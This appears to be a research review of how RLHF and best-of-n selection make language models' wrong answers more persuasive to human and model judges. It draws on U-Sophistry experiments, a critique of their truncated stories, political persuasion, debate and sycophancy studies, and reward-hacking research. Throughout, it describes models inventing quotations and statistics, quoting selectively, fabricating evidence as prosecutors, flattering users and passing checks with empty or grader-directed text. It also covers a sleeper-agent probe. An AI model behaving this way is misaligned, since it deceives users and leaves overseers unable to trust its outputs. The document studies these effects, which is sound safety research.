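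Most evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result does not seem to come from a few gullible people. The share was 71 and 76 per cent of readers under the two reward models, and 90 per cent of programmers. Statistical tests across evaluators gave p-values of 0.003 for each reading run and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten evaluators. The evaluators did not make less effort either. Readers used the full three minutes with both the original and the trained model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

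RLHF also affected how confident the evaluators were. Readers more often said they were certain that a wrong answer was right, while programmers mostly moved to 75 per cent confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programmers knew how difficult the problems were and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. They also warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities, because the payments discouraged people from choosing "unsure".

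### How the wrong outputs changed

Wen and colleagues compared the two models' wrong outputs and read the evaluators' explanations. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals, and both models wrongly chose the answer that publishers would have more money. The reference model gave a loose argument about savings and new authors. The trained model produced what looked like long quotations, which named researchers and included a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The figures were about national economies, so they would not have supported the answer even if they had been real.

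The trained model also used genuine quotations more convincingly. In one story, the question was whether creatures called Belphins were robots or an alien race, and both models wrongly chose the alien race, quoting fragments of the passage. An evaluator noticed that the reference model's quotation did not show that the Belphins weren't robots, but another thought the trained model had given the necessary evidence. Checking that a quotation appears in the passage does not catch this kind of error, because the problem is what the model left out.

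The trained model's logic was also better. The reference model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error, whereas the trained model usually defended the same answer throughout. Its arguments could still confuse cause and effect, but less obviously than the reference model's.

On programming tasks, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the reference model typically failed the first. The model had not seen the evaluators' tests before, but they resembled the simple tests it had been rewarded for passing in training. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluators judged the reference model's program wrong but accepted the trained model's, although the reference model's passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests and the trained model's passed 26.8 per cent.

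The better program in that pair put its main check in a separate function, where a reader could find the mistake. The other used nested loops and conditions that were hard to follow, so evaluators ran tests instead, and it passed them. Wen and colleagues measured this difference across all the wrong programs and found fewer helper functions and more complicated branching after RLHF. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. For example, the reference model wrote a program about a cinema queue that looked up the previous two customers even when there were none, a standard error that evaluators spotted easily.

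Apart from the readability measures, these are selected examples without counts, so they don't show how much each change contributed. They do show that the reference model already invented evidence, so RLHF was not the origin of that behavior. Wen and colleagues did not test whether selection from the reference model's outputs could have raised the false positive rates as much as RLHF did.

### Training on correctness, and a detector that failed

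Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness directly, to check whether the flawed rewards were responsible. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. People then evaluated the outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than in the main experiment.

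This makes it unlikely that PPO by itself makes wrong answers persuasive. In the reading task, however, the comparison changed two things, because the new reward depended only on the chosen answer and so did not encourage the model to write good arguments. Its explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure, which counted as rejection. A reward that favoured both true answers and good arguments might still have made the remaining errors more convincing. The programming result is easier to interpret, because the evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched correctness better.

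Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had developed a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. They recorded the model's activity for a yes and a no to the question of whether it was a helpful AI, and used the difference to score its later outputs. The probe separated the sleeper agent's flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 per cent where guessing would score 50.

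On the model trained with RLHF, the same method did little better than guessing, even after Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and searched for the best settings. They concluded that a detector can work on planted misbehaviour and fail on the kind that arises from ordinary training. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had to distinguish internally between writing sound and flawed code. A model that has learned to pass two easy tests does not need this distinction and may contain no sign that its program is wrong.

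### Stories that stopped after 482 tokens

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to extend the study by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They ran the published code for the reading task with the general reward model and got a similar training curve, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 per cent of answers. The starting model that came with the code already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

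Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which cut each one off after 482 tokens. That is about a tenth of the average passage and far less than the 4,096 tokens that Llama 2 can process. They then gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases it didn't. A model that answered the remaining 12 to 14 per cent perfectly and guessed the rest would be right only about 56 per cent of the time, unless it could find clues in the wording of the questions.

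The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. The task-specific model was also trained without the stories. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs, even though that model received part of it. Readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

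With this set-up, the answering model usually couldn't know the right answer, and the judge couldn't check it. Choosing a letter and making the argument sound good was close to the best available strategy. The flat accuracy in the two reading runs is therefore weak evidence that RLHF favours persuasion over truth, because the model had little opportunity to become more accurate. (It wasn't completely without opportunity, if the run that rewarded correctness used the same shortened stories, since accuracy rose there.)

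The code for the programming task also cut problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which truncated about a third of them, and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this could have favoured dense code, which is harder for people to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

### What happened after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model. Because Llama 2 can't process such long texts, they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model write its reasoning before choosing an answer, whereas the original model had chosen first and explained afterwards. Their new prompts described a check that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word.

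Training this model against a reward model learned from ordinary human preferences raised its accuracy on the task from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

To find out which fix mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original code, which contradicts their claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original simulation. Either the newer model or the new prompts must also have contributed, but the researchers did not test these separately.

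Their definition of reward hacking is also narrower than U-Sophistry. They looked for reward rising while accuracy fell, whereas Wen and colleagues found that wrong answers became more convincing while accuracy stayed flat. If the reward rose in the test with shortened stories, the model may have learned to argue more persuasively for its guesses, which is the behaviour in dispute. Only human evaluators could have shown whether it had.

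Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so their result does not measure persuasion. It is still relevant because, they argue, fooling the reward model is generally a precondition for fooling people. They repaired only one of the three settings because they had an academic budget and each run needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days. After the repairs, 28 per cent of answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how many of those a hurried reader would accept.

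The improvement in accuracy would probably outweigh any such effect for users. If evaluators accepted 46.7 per cent of wrong answers before the repaired training and 70.2 per cent afterwards, as in the original study, the number of wrong answers they accepted would still fall from about 24 to about 20 per 100 answers. Neither study rules out this outcome for a well-built training process.

### The reply

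The original researchers stood by their claim in their reply to the critique, saying that they had deliberately designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception. They had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. Many training processes, including all those based on human preferences, use rewards that a model can exploit, and in the researchers' view this doesn't make every resulting misbehaviour intentional.

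They defended the shortened stories by saying that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long texts. Leading AI companies may be able to afford training on full documents, but many other developers can't. They said the missing passage simulated weak supervision, since people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer a model gives. Earlier research had also used judges who didn't have the full text.

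Chandna and colleagues had already objected to this last comparison. The judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a debate between two sides or a tool that verified quotations. Without the story or such help, a judge can only assess how persuasive an argument sounds.

The reply describes the experiment as a "model organism", meaning a system that researchers build to display a problem so that they can study it. This is a reasonable purpose, but the original paper presented the work differently. Wen and colleagues contrasted their study with others that used rewards designed to be hacked, and wrote that U-Sophistry "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". A reward model that has never seen the text in question is hard to describe as standard practice. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that ordinary RLHF produces U-Sophistry to this extent, though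 the effect can still count as unintended, since nobody set out to make the model mislead people.

### What remains of the result

The dispute is about how natural the set-up was and how large the effect would be elsewhere. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and consider the risk plausible for future models. They also don't contest the evaluators' verdicts. People accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. This included arguments for the same wrong answers to the same questions, and a tendency to pick one letter does not explain why those arguments had become more convincing.

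The critique weakens the programming result less than the reading result. The shortened prompts affected a minority of problems, though nobody has rerun the experiment without them. But the experiment's reward also had an obvious weakness. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, and the evaluators then judged programs largely with a few easy tests, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to pass them. The result shows that when training rewards a model for satisfying a judge's shortcut, the judge can miss errors by relying on it. How often this happens with a broader set of training tests remains unknown.

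The reading experiment still shows a limit on judges that have no access to the story. If the creatures in the Belphin story were robots in one version and aliens in another, a reward model given only the question, the possible answers and the argument would have to give the same argument the same score in both cases. Its score can reflect the truth only to the extent that true answers tend to sound better. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning would both favour plausible arguments under this judge, and switching between them wouldn't give it the story.

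Each story has different facts, so the main thing a model can carry from one story to the next when trained under such a judge is a way of arguing. This agrees with Yue and Vance (2026), who found in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that a rewarded form of answer spreads to new questions, while a rewarded wrong answer mostly doesn't spread beyond the question it was given for.

Later studies have found related effects without repeating Wen and colleagues' experiment. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised both evaluators' ratings and the frequency of four kinds of misleading language. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using its own verdicts as the reward. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's verdicts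 did not become more inflated.

Zhou's judge saw the whole problem and could in principle have solved it, so a judge can end up rewarding plausibility even when it has all the source text. But Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by not letting it write out its reasoning. When the model could reason in full, it started at 84 per cent accuracy, and after training the judge's acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points. The shortened stories similarly handicapped Wen and colleagues' reading model. A model that can seldom find the right answer produces many more wrong ones, and it can gain from training mainly by making them convincing.

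## What selection alone has done to people and to model judges

Wen and colleagues did not compare RLHF with selection. To do so directly, researchers would sample many answers to each question from the original model, have a judge pick one, and ask people to evaluate the chosen answers. The closest existing experiments cover parts of this. Researchers leave the model's weights unchanged, select the replies that a judge expects to be most persuasive, and measure how people or language models respond. In some experiments, researchers assign the model a wrong answer to defend, while in others the model makes its own errors. Experiments with assigned errors can measure how convincing selection makes a falsehood, but not how often users would encounter one.

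### The most persuasive of twelve replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and then rated it again. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

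The researchers built a judge by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. In the second study, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the judge predicted would change their mind most. In the third study, the persuading model wrote 20.

The effect of selection compounds when it is applied at every turn. A type of reply can become at most 12 times as likely at any one turn, but a particular sequence of seven replies can become up to 12^7 (about 36 million) times as likely. By the best-of-n formula, each turn adds at most 1.57 nats of KL divergence, so seven turns can add up to about 11 nats, slightly more than a single selection from 60,000 answers.

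Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the positions to argue but did not ask for falsehoods. Most positions were matters of policy, which have no gold label, and the judge only predicted persuasion. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract every checkable claim and a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

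The second study applied selection to two openly available models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.1. It also tested fine-tuning the models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. Each participant talked to a model with selection, fine-tuning, both or neither. The table gives the average effect of each method.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
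|---|---|---|
| Selection from 12 replies | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | +0.26 points | +4.89 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues report a persuasive effect of 7.3 points without selection or fine-tuning, so selection raised the effect by about a third. With selection, the smaller Llama model's effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The small gain from fine-tuning could easily be due to chance.

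Only selection made the models more persuasive and less accurate, although fine-tuning was the method that changed their weights. This is weak evidence about training in general, because the two methods used different information. Selection used a reward model that compared replies to the same person at the same point in a conversation. Fine-tuning copied whole successful conversations, some of which may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. Many of these conversations probably came from GPT-4o, whose claims seem to have been more accurate than the smaller Llama model's, which might explain why fine-tuning improved accuracy.

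The two methods did not noticeably interfere with each other's effect on persuasion. If their effects on accuracy are also additive, a model with both would be more persuasive than the original and about 2.7 points more accurate. Someone who checked only that model would not see that selection was lowering its accuracy.

### Whether the falsehoods did the persuading

Replies became more persuasive and less accurate under selection, and there are two possible explanations. People may find false claims more persuasive than true ones, perhaps because a model can invent whatever evidence suits its case. Or replies full of information may persuade people whether or not the information is true, and a model that makes more claims may get more of them wrong.

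Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Telling the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, rather than facts and evidence, raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, though that difference could be due to chance. The reported p-value of 0.157 implies a margin of error of about one point, so the instruction probably didn't raise persuasion by more than 0.3 points. Selection had lowered accuracy by a similar amount but raised persuasion by 2.32 points. It is hard to attribute much of that gain to the falsehoods, unless those favoured by selection were much more persuasive than those the model fabricated on request.

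They also compared all the conditions in their experiments and found that, among those with the same total number of claims, the ones with more false claims were not reliably more persuasive. This is an average over very different conditions, so particular falsehoods may still have worked very well.

The reward model favoured replies with more information. Selection added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation on the Llama models. Across eight prompted persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with a persuasive effect 0.30 points larger. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added. The selected replies were probably better in other ways too, such as making claims more relevant to what the participant had just written.

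A rough count shows what selection does to the number of falsehoods. Over all conditions, the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. If selection adds 1.15 claims and raises the share of inaccurate ones by 2.2 points, the number of false claims rises to about 1.2 per conversation. A little over half of this increase comes from the model making more claims at the old error rate. True claims also rise, from 4.7 to 5.5. (The Llama models' own averages would give somewhat different figures.)

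These false claims look like surfaced errors. A model that gets about one claim in six wrong will include some mistakes in almost any set of 12 replies, so selection doesn't depend on finding an unusual one. Selection makes falsehoods more frequent, but nothing in the data suggests that it makes each one more convincing. The increase in U-Sophistry that Wen and colleagues reported was different because their evaluators became more likely to accept the same wrong answer.

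Accuracy changed more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two are of equal scale and attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training. The details of that training are not public, and the comparison doesn't show which part of it was responsible. Still, developers can evidently change a model's persuasiveness and accuracy by more than this kind of selection does.

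### The same wrong answer, argued better

Fixing the wrong answer in advance lets an experiment test whether selection makes an individual error more convincing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions from QuALITY, the dataset in Wen and colleagues' reading task, and likewise kept one right answer and one tempting wrong answer to each. The models arguing about the answers could read the story, but the judge could not.

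The researchers tried two main arrangements. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. In a consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. A tool marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, and the judges were told to trust only those. The researchers point out that without such a tool, a model could defend a wrong answer by making up a different story.

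In the main experiments, debaters and consultants wrote 16 drafts of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which also had no access to the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade the judge. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The consultancy figures show how much more often judges accepted right answers than wrong ones. Half the consultants argue for the right answer, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. An accuracy of 54 per cent therefore means that the language model accepted right answers only 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For people, the gap was 56 points.

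To isolate the effect of selection, Khan and colleagues varied the number of drafts each argument was chosen from, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. As the number rose, consultants defending the wrong answer became more persuasive relative to those defending the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. The answers and the models' weights stayed the same, so selection alone can make a judge less accurate.

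In debate, selection had the opposite effect and raised the judge's accuracy. It improved both sides, but it helped the side with the right answer more. A debater can expose a weak point in an opponent's argument by quoting the passage the opponent left out, while a lone consultant has no opponent to do this.

It is less certain how far the decline in consultancy extends to people, because the human judges in the final test only saw arguments picked from 16 drafts. In a separate trial, people judged Claude 2.1 with four drafts and GPT-3.5 with 16, and both were much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo when they defended wrong answers, but this trial changed the model as well as the selection. In the main experiment with language models, GPT-4-Turbo both picked the drafts and judged the results, so selection could exploit its particular preferences. When the researchers used a different model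 to pick the debaters' drafts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge was lower and improved less clearly with selection.

### How the wrong consultants won

Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every case in their final human test in which a judge chose the wrong answer. Judges did so in 161 of 953 judgements, with an error rate of 22 per cent in consultancies and 12 per cent in debates. A single error could have several causes.

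In 74 per cent of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. The consultant quoted real passages that seemed to support its case and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges who asked for contrary evidence often didn't get it, and then could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. In 14 per cent of the failures, the judge trusted a consultant who gave no plausible evidence, and in 11 per cent the judge misread or missed something.

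The trained model in Wen and colleagues' study misled an evaluator about the Belphins in the same way, and the quotation tool did not prevent this, though it helped overall. In a further test, judges were more accurate with quotations alone and less accurate with arguments alone.

Failed debates had a different main cause. In 67 per cent of them, the debater with the right answer chose poor evidence, sometimes overlooking a passage that would have settled the question. Selection can't correct this if none of the 16 drafts contains the passage. Even if one does, selection may fail because the model that picks the draft doesn't have access to the story and so can't identify the decisive quotation.

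These errors only partly fit the description of surfaced errors. The consultants had to defend the wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would choose it freely. However, the misleading arguments came from the model's existing abilities, and 16 tries per round were enough to find better ones. Evidently, a model told to defend a wrong answer can do so with selective quotation, without any training on a judge's approval.

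### How much the drafts differ

Selection can only improve on a typical draft if the judge rates the drafts differently. Suppose the ratings follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 points for arguments defending the right answer and 6 points for those defending the wrong one. Picking the highest-rated of 16 drafts then raises the average rating by about 3.5 points for the right answer and more than 10 points for the wrong one.

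There is some evidence for such a difference. In the debates, Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the 16 drafts varied more when the debater was defending the wrong answer. They suggest that there are many poor ways to defend a wrong answer and that selection discards them. Their models also often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, although the researchers adjusted the prompts to reduce this. A draft that concedes is unlikely to be selected, so a user would seldom see it.

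Khan and colleagues think selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones because earlier RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room to improve the wrong side. If they are right, selection partly undoes an effect of RLHF that made the models' errors easier to recognise.

Variation between drafts may also explain why selection increased the persuasiveness of commercial models less in the political experiments. Across GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it raised the persuasive effect by an average of only 0.63 points, from a baseline that Hackenburg and colleagues put at 9.8. In the second study, selection had no measurable effect on these models. In the third, where the judge chose from 20 replies, the gain was 0.80 points, and the number of claims rose by just 0.32 per conversation.

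The researchers suggest that heavily trained models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. This would easily outweigh the larger number of candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 12 to 20 candidates raises the best one's expected score only from 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations above average, whereas halving the spread of the replies halves the gain. The commercial models were also more persuasive to begin with, so training may already have made them persuasive by default. But they differ from the Llama models in size and in many other ways, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

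A small gain from selection therefore doesn't mean a model's replies are harmless. A model that nearly always gives the same persuasive but inaccurate reply would gain nothing from selection, because every draft would be equally misleading.

When Khan and colleagues went from 16 drafts to 32, GPT-4-Turbo debaters gained nothing further. They had also raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and they suspect that this made the arguments too varied. Hackenburg and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound on what selection can do, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same persuasion strategy. A reward model that could also choose between strategies would have had more variation to choose from.

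### Wrong answers that nobody assigned

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used errors that the models had made on their own. Two language models answered difficult multiple-choice questions independently, and the researchers kept the questions on which the models disagreed and one was right. The models then discussed each question for up to five turns. Unlike debaters, they could change their minds. They were supposed to find the specific point they disagreed on and settle it. A weaker model then chose the final answer.

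In a small side experiment, one of the models wrote one, two or four versions of each message, and the other model, instructed not to check facts, picked the version it found most persuasive. The table shows how many of 126 graduate-level science questions the final judge got right.

| Versions of each message | Selection of GPT-4o's messages | Selection of Claude Sonnet 4's messages |
|---|---|---|
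| 1 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 90 | 87 |
| 4 | 89 | 84 |

The largest change is five questions, about one standard error, so the results show no clear effect in either direction, though an effect of a few questions would be hard to detect in a sample this size. GPT-4o had started with the right answer on only about 50 of the questions. If selection had made its messages more convincing regardless of truth, GPT-4o would have had more chances to talk Claude out of a right answer than into one, and accuracy should have fallen, but it rose slightly.

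Several things may explain the difference from the consultancies. Choosing among four versions can make a rare misleading argument at most four times as likely. The model that picked the message also had enough knowledge of the subject to produce its own answer, whereas the judge in a consultancy had not read the story. And selection affected the discussion between the two models more than it affected the judge, which nearly always accepted an answer once the two models agreed on it. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini as judge accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers.

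Without selection, the judge got 41 questions wrong. Because it accepted almost everything, nearly all of these errors must have been wrong answers on which both models had agreed. With selection, it got between 36 and 42 questions wrong. The experiment therefore found no sign that selection made naturally arising errors more frequent. It also can't show whether selection made the arguments for them more convincing, because the judge accepted almost all arguments anyway.

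Jiang and colleagues' main results also limit what one can conclude from the success of debate. Averaged over three sets of expert questions, their judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time after a debate and 57.0 per cent after reading separate arguments from the two models. These debates did not use selection. The judges had the full question but often lacked the knowledge to follow the arguments, so they may have found an opponent's objection no easier to assess than the original mistake.

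### A judge that rewards agreement

A judge can also favour wrong answers because the user already believes them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied this tendency in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They call it sycophancy and define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. The model is free to correct the user's mistaken view in these cases.

GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each reply was, and a statistical model used these features to predict which reply people had preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors, though any single feature changed the probability of being preferred by at most about 6 per cent. People also favoured truthful replies. A reward model trained on such choices will therefore learn to reward both agreement and truthfulness, which conflict when the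 user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues then used best-of-n selection with the reward model from the training of Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. Stronger selection increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They suggest this is because agreement is only one of several qualities that raise a draft's score. A better draft that corrects the user can still score higher than an agreeable one that is vague or badly written.

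A second test changed only the judge. The researchers gave the same reward model a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers, which made it less likely to reward agreement. Selection with this judge returned more truthful answers than selection with the ordinary one. The answering model could therefore produce more truthful answers, and selection with the ordinary judge had missed some of them.

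This test measured how often the selected answers were truthful, with a reward model as the judge. To test individual falsehoods, Sharma and colleagues also had people and reward models choose between well-written replies that confirmed a user's mistaken belief and replies that corrected it. Both tended to prefer the correction but sometimes chose the falsehood. Some sycophantic answers are therefore convincing enough to beat a correct one, but these comparisons don't show whether more selection makes such answers more convincing.

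Sycophantic drafts are easy to find. Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants that had already been trained with human feedback. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when a user challenged its answer. The accuracy of a version of Llama 2 fell by as much as 27 per cent when the user suggested a wrong answer. If such an assistant serves as the reference model, a sycophantic answer that best-of-n returns counts as a surfaced error, even if the assistant learned sycophancy in that earlier training.

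## Whether reinforcement learning invents new errors or amplifies old ones

If a model fools its judge more often after reinforcement learning, training may have amplified errors that the reference model already made occasionally, or it may have built up, over many updates, behaviour that the reference model almost never showed. Telling these apart requires measuring the model before and after training. Several studies from 2026 did this, but none tested whether the outputs fooled people. Most used an automatic checker as the judge. The study closest to Wen and colleagues' subject trained models to persuade another language model.

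### Prosecutors whose juror can't see the evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used the records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger language model, that the defendant was guilty. After each turn, the juror stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in this probability over the three turns, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. They trained the prosecutor with GRPO for 100 steps on 1,121 of the trials and tested it on the other 100.

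The juror, which is the judge here, had only the information the prosecutor gave it. It couldn't check a claim against the list of evidence, much as the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task couldn't check an argument against the story. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest about what it presented, but it received no reward for doing so.

The sceptical juror started with a 10 per cent probability of convicting, so the largest possible rise was 90 percentage points. Qwen3-4B raised the probability by an average of 49 points before training and 86 after it, and Qwen3-8B by 37 before and 86 after. Over the same 100 training steps, the number of fabricated claims, meaning evidence that wasn't on the list, rose from about one per trial to more than six. After training, nearly every trial contained at least one, compared with 73 per cent of trials when the juror started at 50 per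 cent. Training therefore produced more fabrication when the juror was harder to persuade.

Qwen3-8B's fabricated claims more than doubled after training even in two tasks that the training did not include. In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient. Best-of-n selection on trials could not have caused this increase, although selection within the two tasks, with the same kind of reward, might also have raised fabrication.

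The reference model already averaged one fabrication per trial, so selecting from a handful of drafts would often yield one. Whether it would yield six depends on whether the selection is among complete attempts or among candidates at each turn. If fabrications occurred at random, averaging one per trial, about one trial in 1,700 would contain six or more, and a set of sixteen complete attempts would include such a trial only about 1 per cent of the time. But 4.5 per cent of single turns would contain two or more. If the model wrote sixteen candidates at every turn, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, about half the turns would have at least one candidate with two or more fabrications. Real fabrications probably cluster, which would make both events more common. A single invented claim is therefore a surfaced error, while a case that rests on six could count as surfaced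 or learned, depending on the method of selection.

### Tactics that worked before training

Wei and colleagues also examined which tactics worked. They collected 8,800 conversations on the test trials from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and a language model marked which of 42 tactics each conversation contained. Eleven tactics, such as threats and false promises, counted as misaligned, and the other 31, such as logical argument, counted as acceptable. They then correlated each tactic with the juror's final probability of convicting, after removing average differences between trials and between experimental set-ups.

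Three misaligned tactics had some of the strongest correlations: fabricating evidence, distorting real evidence, and telling the juror outright what to believe. They also grew most during training, as one would expect if training amplifies whatever already earns reward.

The correlations do not fully explain the result, because several acceptable tactics, including logical argument, also went with larger rises. Wei and colleagues suggest that training is free to favour whichever rewarding tactics are easiest to discover. Of the 44 prompts, 42 told the model to use only one named tactic. Running every prompt 100 times with each of two models would give exactly 8,800 conversations. If that is how the total came about, about 95 per cent of the conversations had a dictated tactic. In that case, the correlations are good evidence of what moves the juror but weak evidence of how often the untrained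 model would choose each tactic by itself.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the starting frequency of misaligned tactics by first training the models to imitate conversations that contained none. For Qwen3-4B, imitating examples from GPT-5.4-mini cut the number of misaligned tactics per trial by 45 per cent. Reinforcement learning with the same reward then quickly brought them back, though they remained less common than in the ordinary model after the same number of steps. If training amplifies existing tactics, making a rewarded tactic half as common should delay its growth without preventing it, and this is roughly what happened.

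### Losing the ability to spot a fabrication

Training also made the model more likely to accept fabrications as true, which selection does not do. Wei and colleagues took 100 fabricated claims from each of three versions of the model, saved before training, halfway through and at the end, and asked every version whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Later versions accepted more of the same claims. All versions made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial, while still playing the prosecutor, than when asked separately.

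The cause of the change is uncertain because the test contained only fabrications. A model that had become more likely to answer "true" to any question about the case would show the same decline as one that had become worse at keeping track of the evidence. Including genuine claims in the test would have distinguished the two.

The decline doesn't seem to drive the fabrication. When the researchers added training in detecting fabrications, the models became almost perfect at it but still used about as many misaligned tactics. A penalty for misaligned tactics more than halved their number after 200 steps but did not noticeably improve detection. A model's ability to recognise a false claim and its tendency to make one can evidently change separately.

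### Predicting the first exploit

If training amplifies what the reference model already writes, sampling that model's outputs should reveal which of the judge's weaknesses training will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Their judges were seven language models that compared each response with the correct answer, and a rule-based checker supplied the gold label. They studied 14 types of response that contain no mathematics but that some judges accept, such as stray punctuation, an opening phrase with nothing after it, a bare assertion that the answer is correct, and text disguised as an instruction to the grader.

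Each training step used 256 responses. The researchers multiplied 256 by the share of responses of a given type and by the probability that the judge accepts that type. They call the result exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded responses of that type per step. The invented figures in the table show why both factors matter.

| Type | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure |
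|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 20% | 2.0 |
| B | 0.3% | 95% | 0.7 |
| C | 1.2% | 80% | 2.5 |

The model writes type A errors most often and the judge accepts type B errors most readily, but type C errors are rewarded fastest, so training should reinforce them first.

Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs of 300 steps each. Every ten steps they graded 200 responses and counted the wrong responses of each type that the judge accepted. They considered a type exploited once the share of such responses was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive gradings. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the type exploited first had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that type in 6 of these runs, and the share of responses alone in 2. In 5 runs the type exploited first, like type C, ranked highest on neither factor.

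The researchers then predicted the outcomes of ten more runs before training began. Four of these repeated an earlier run with a rule that made the judge reject one type, and predictions of the winning type based on exposure were right in three. In the other six, the reference model produced only two of the types in quantity. It produced one more often, but the judge accepted the other at a higher rate. Predictions based on exposure were right in all six, and exploitation in each run began within the predicted range of steps.

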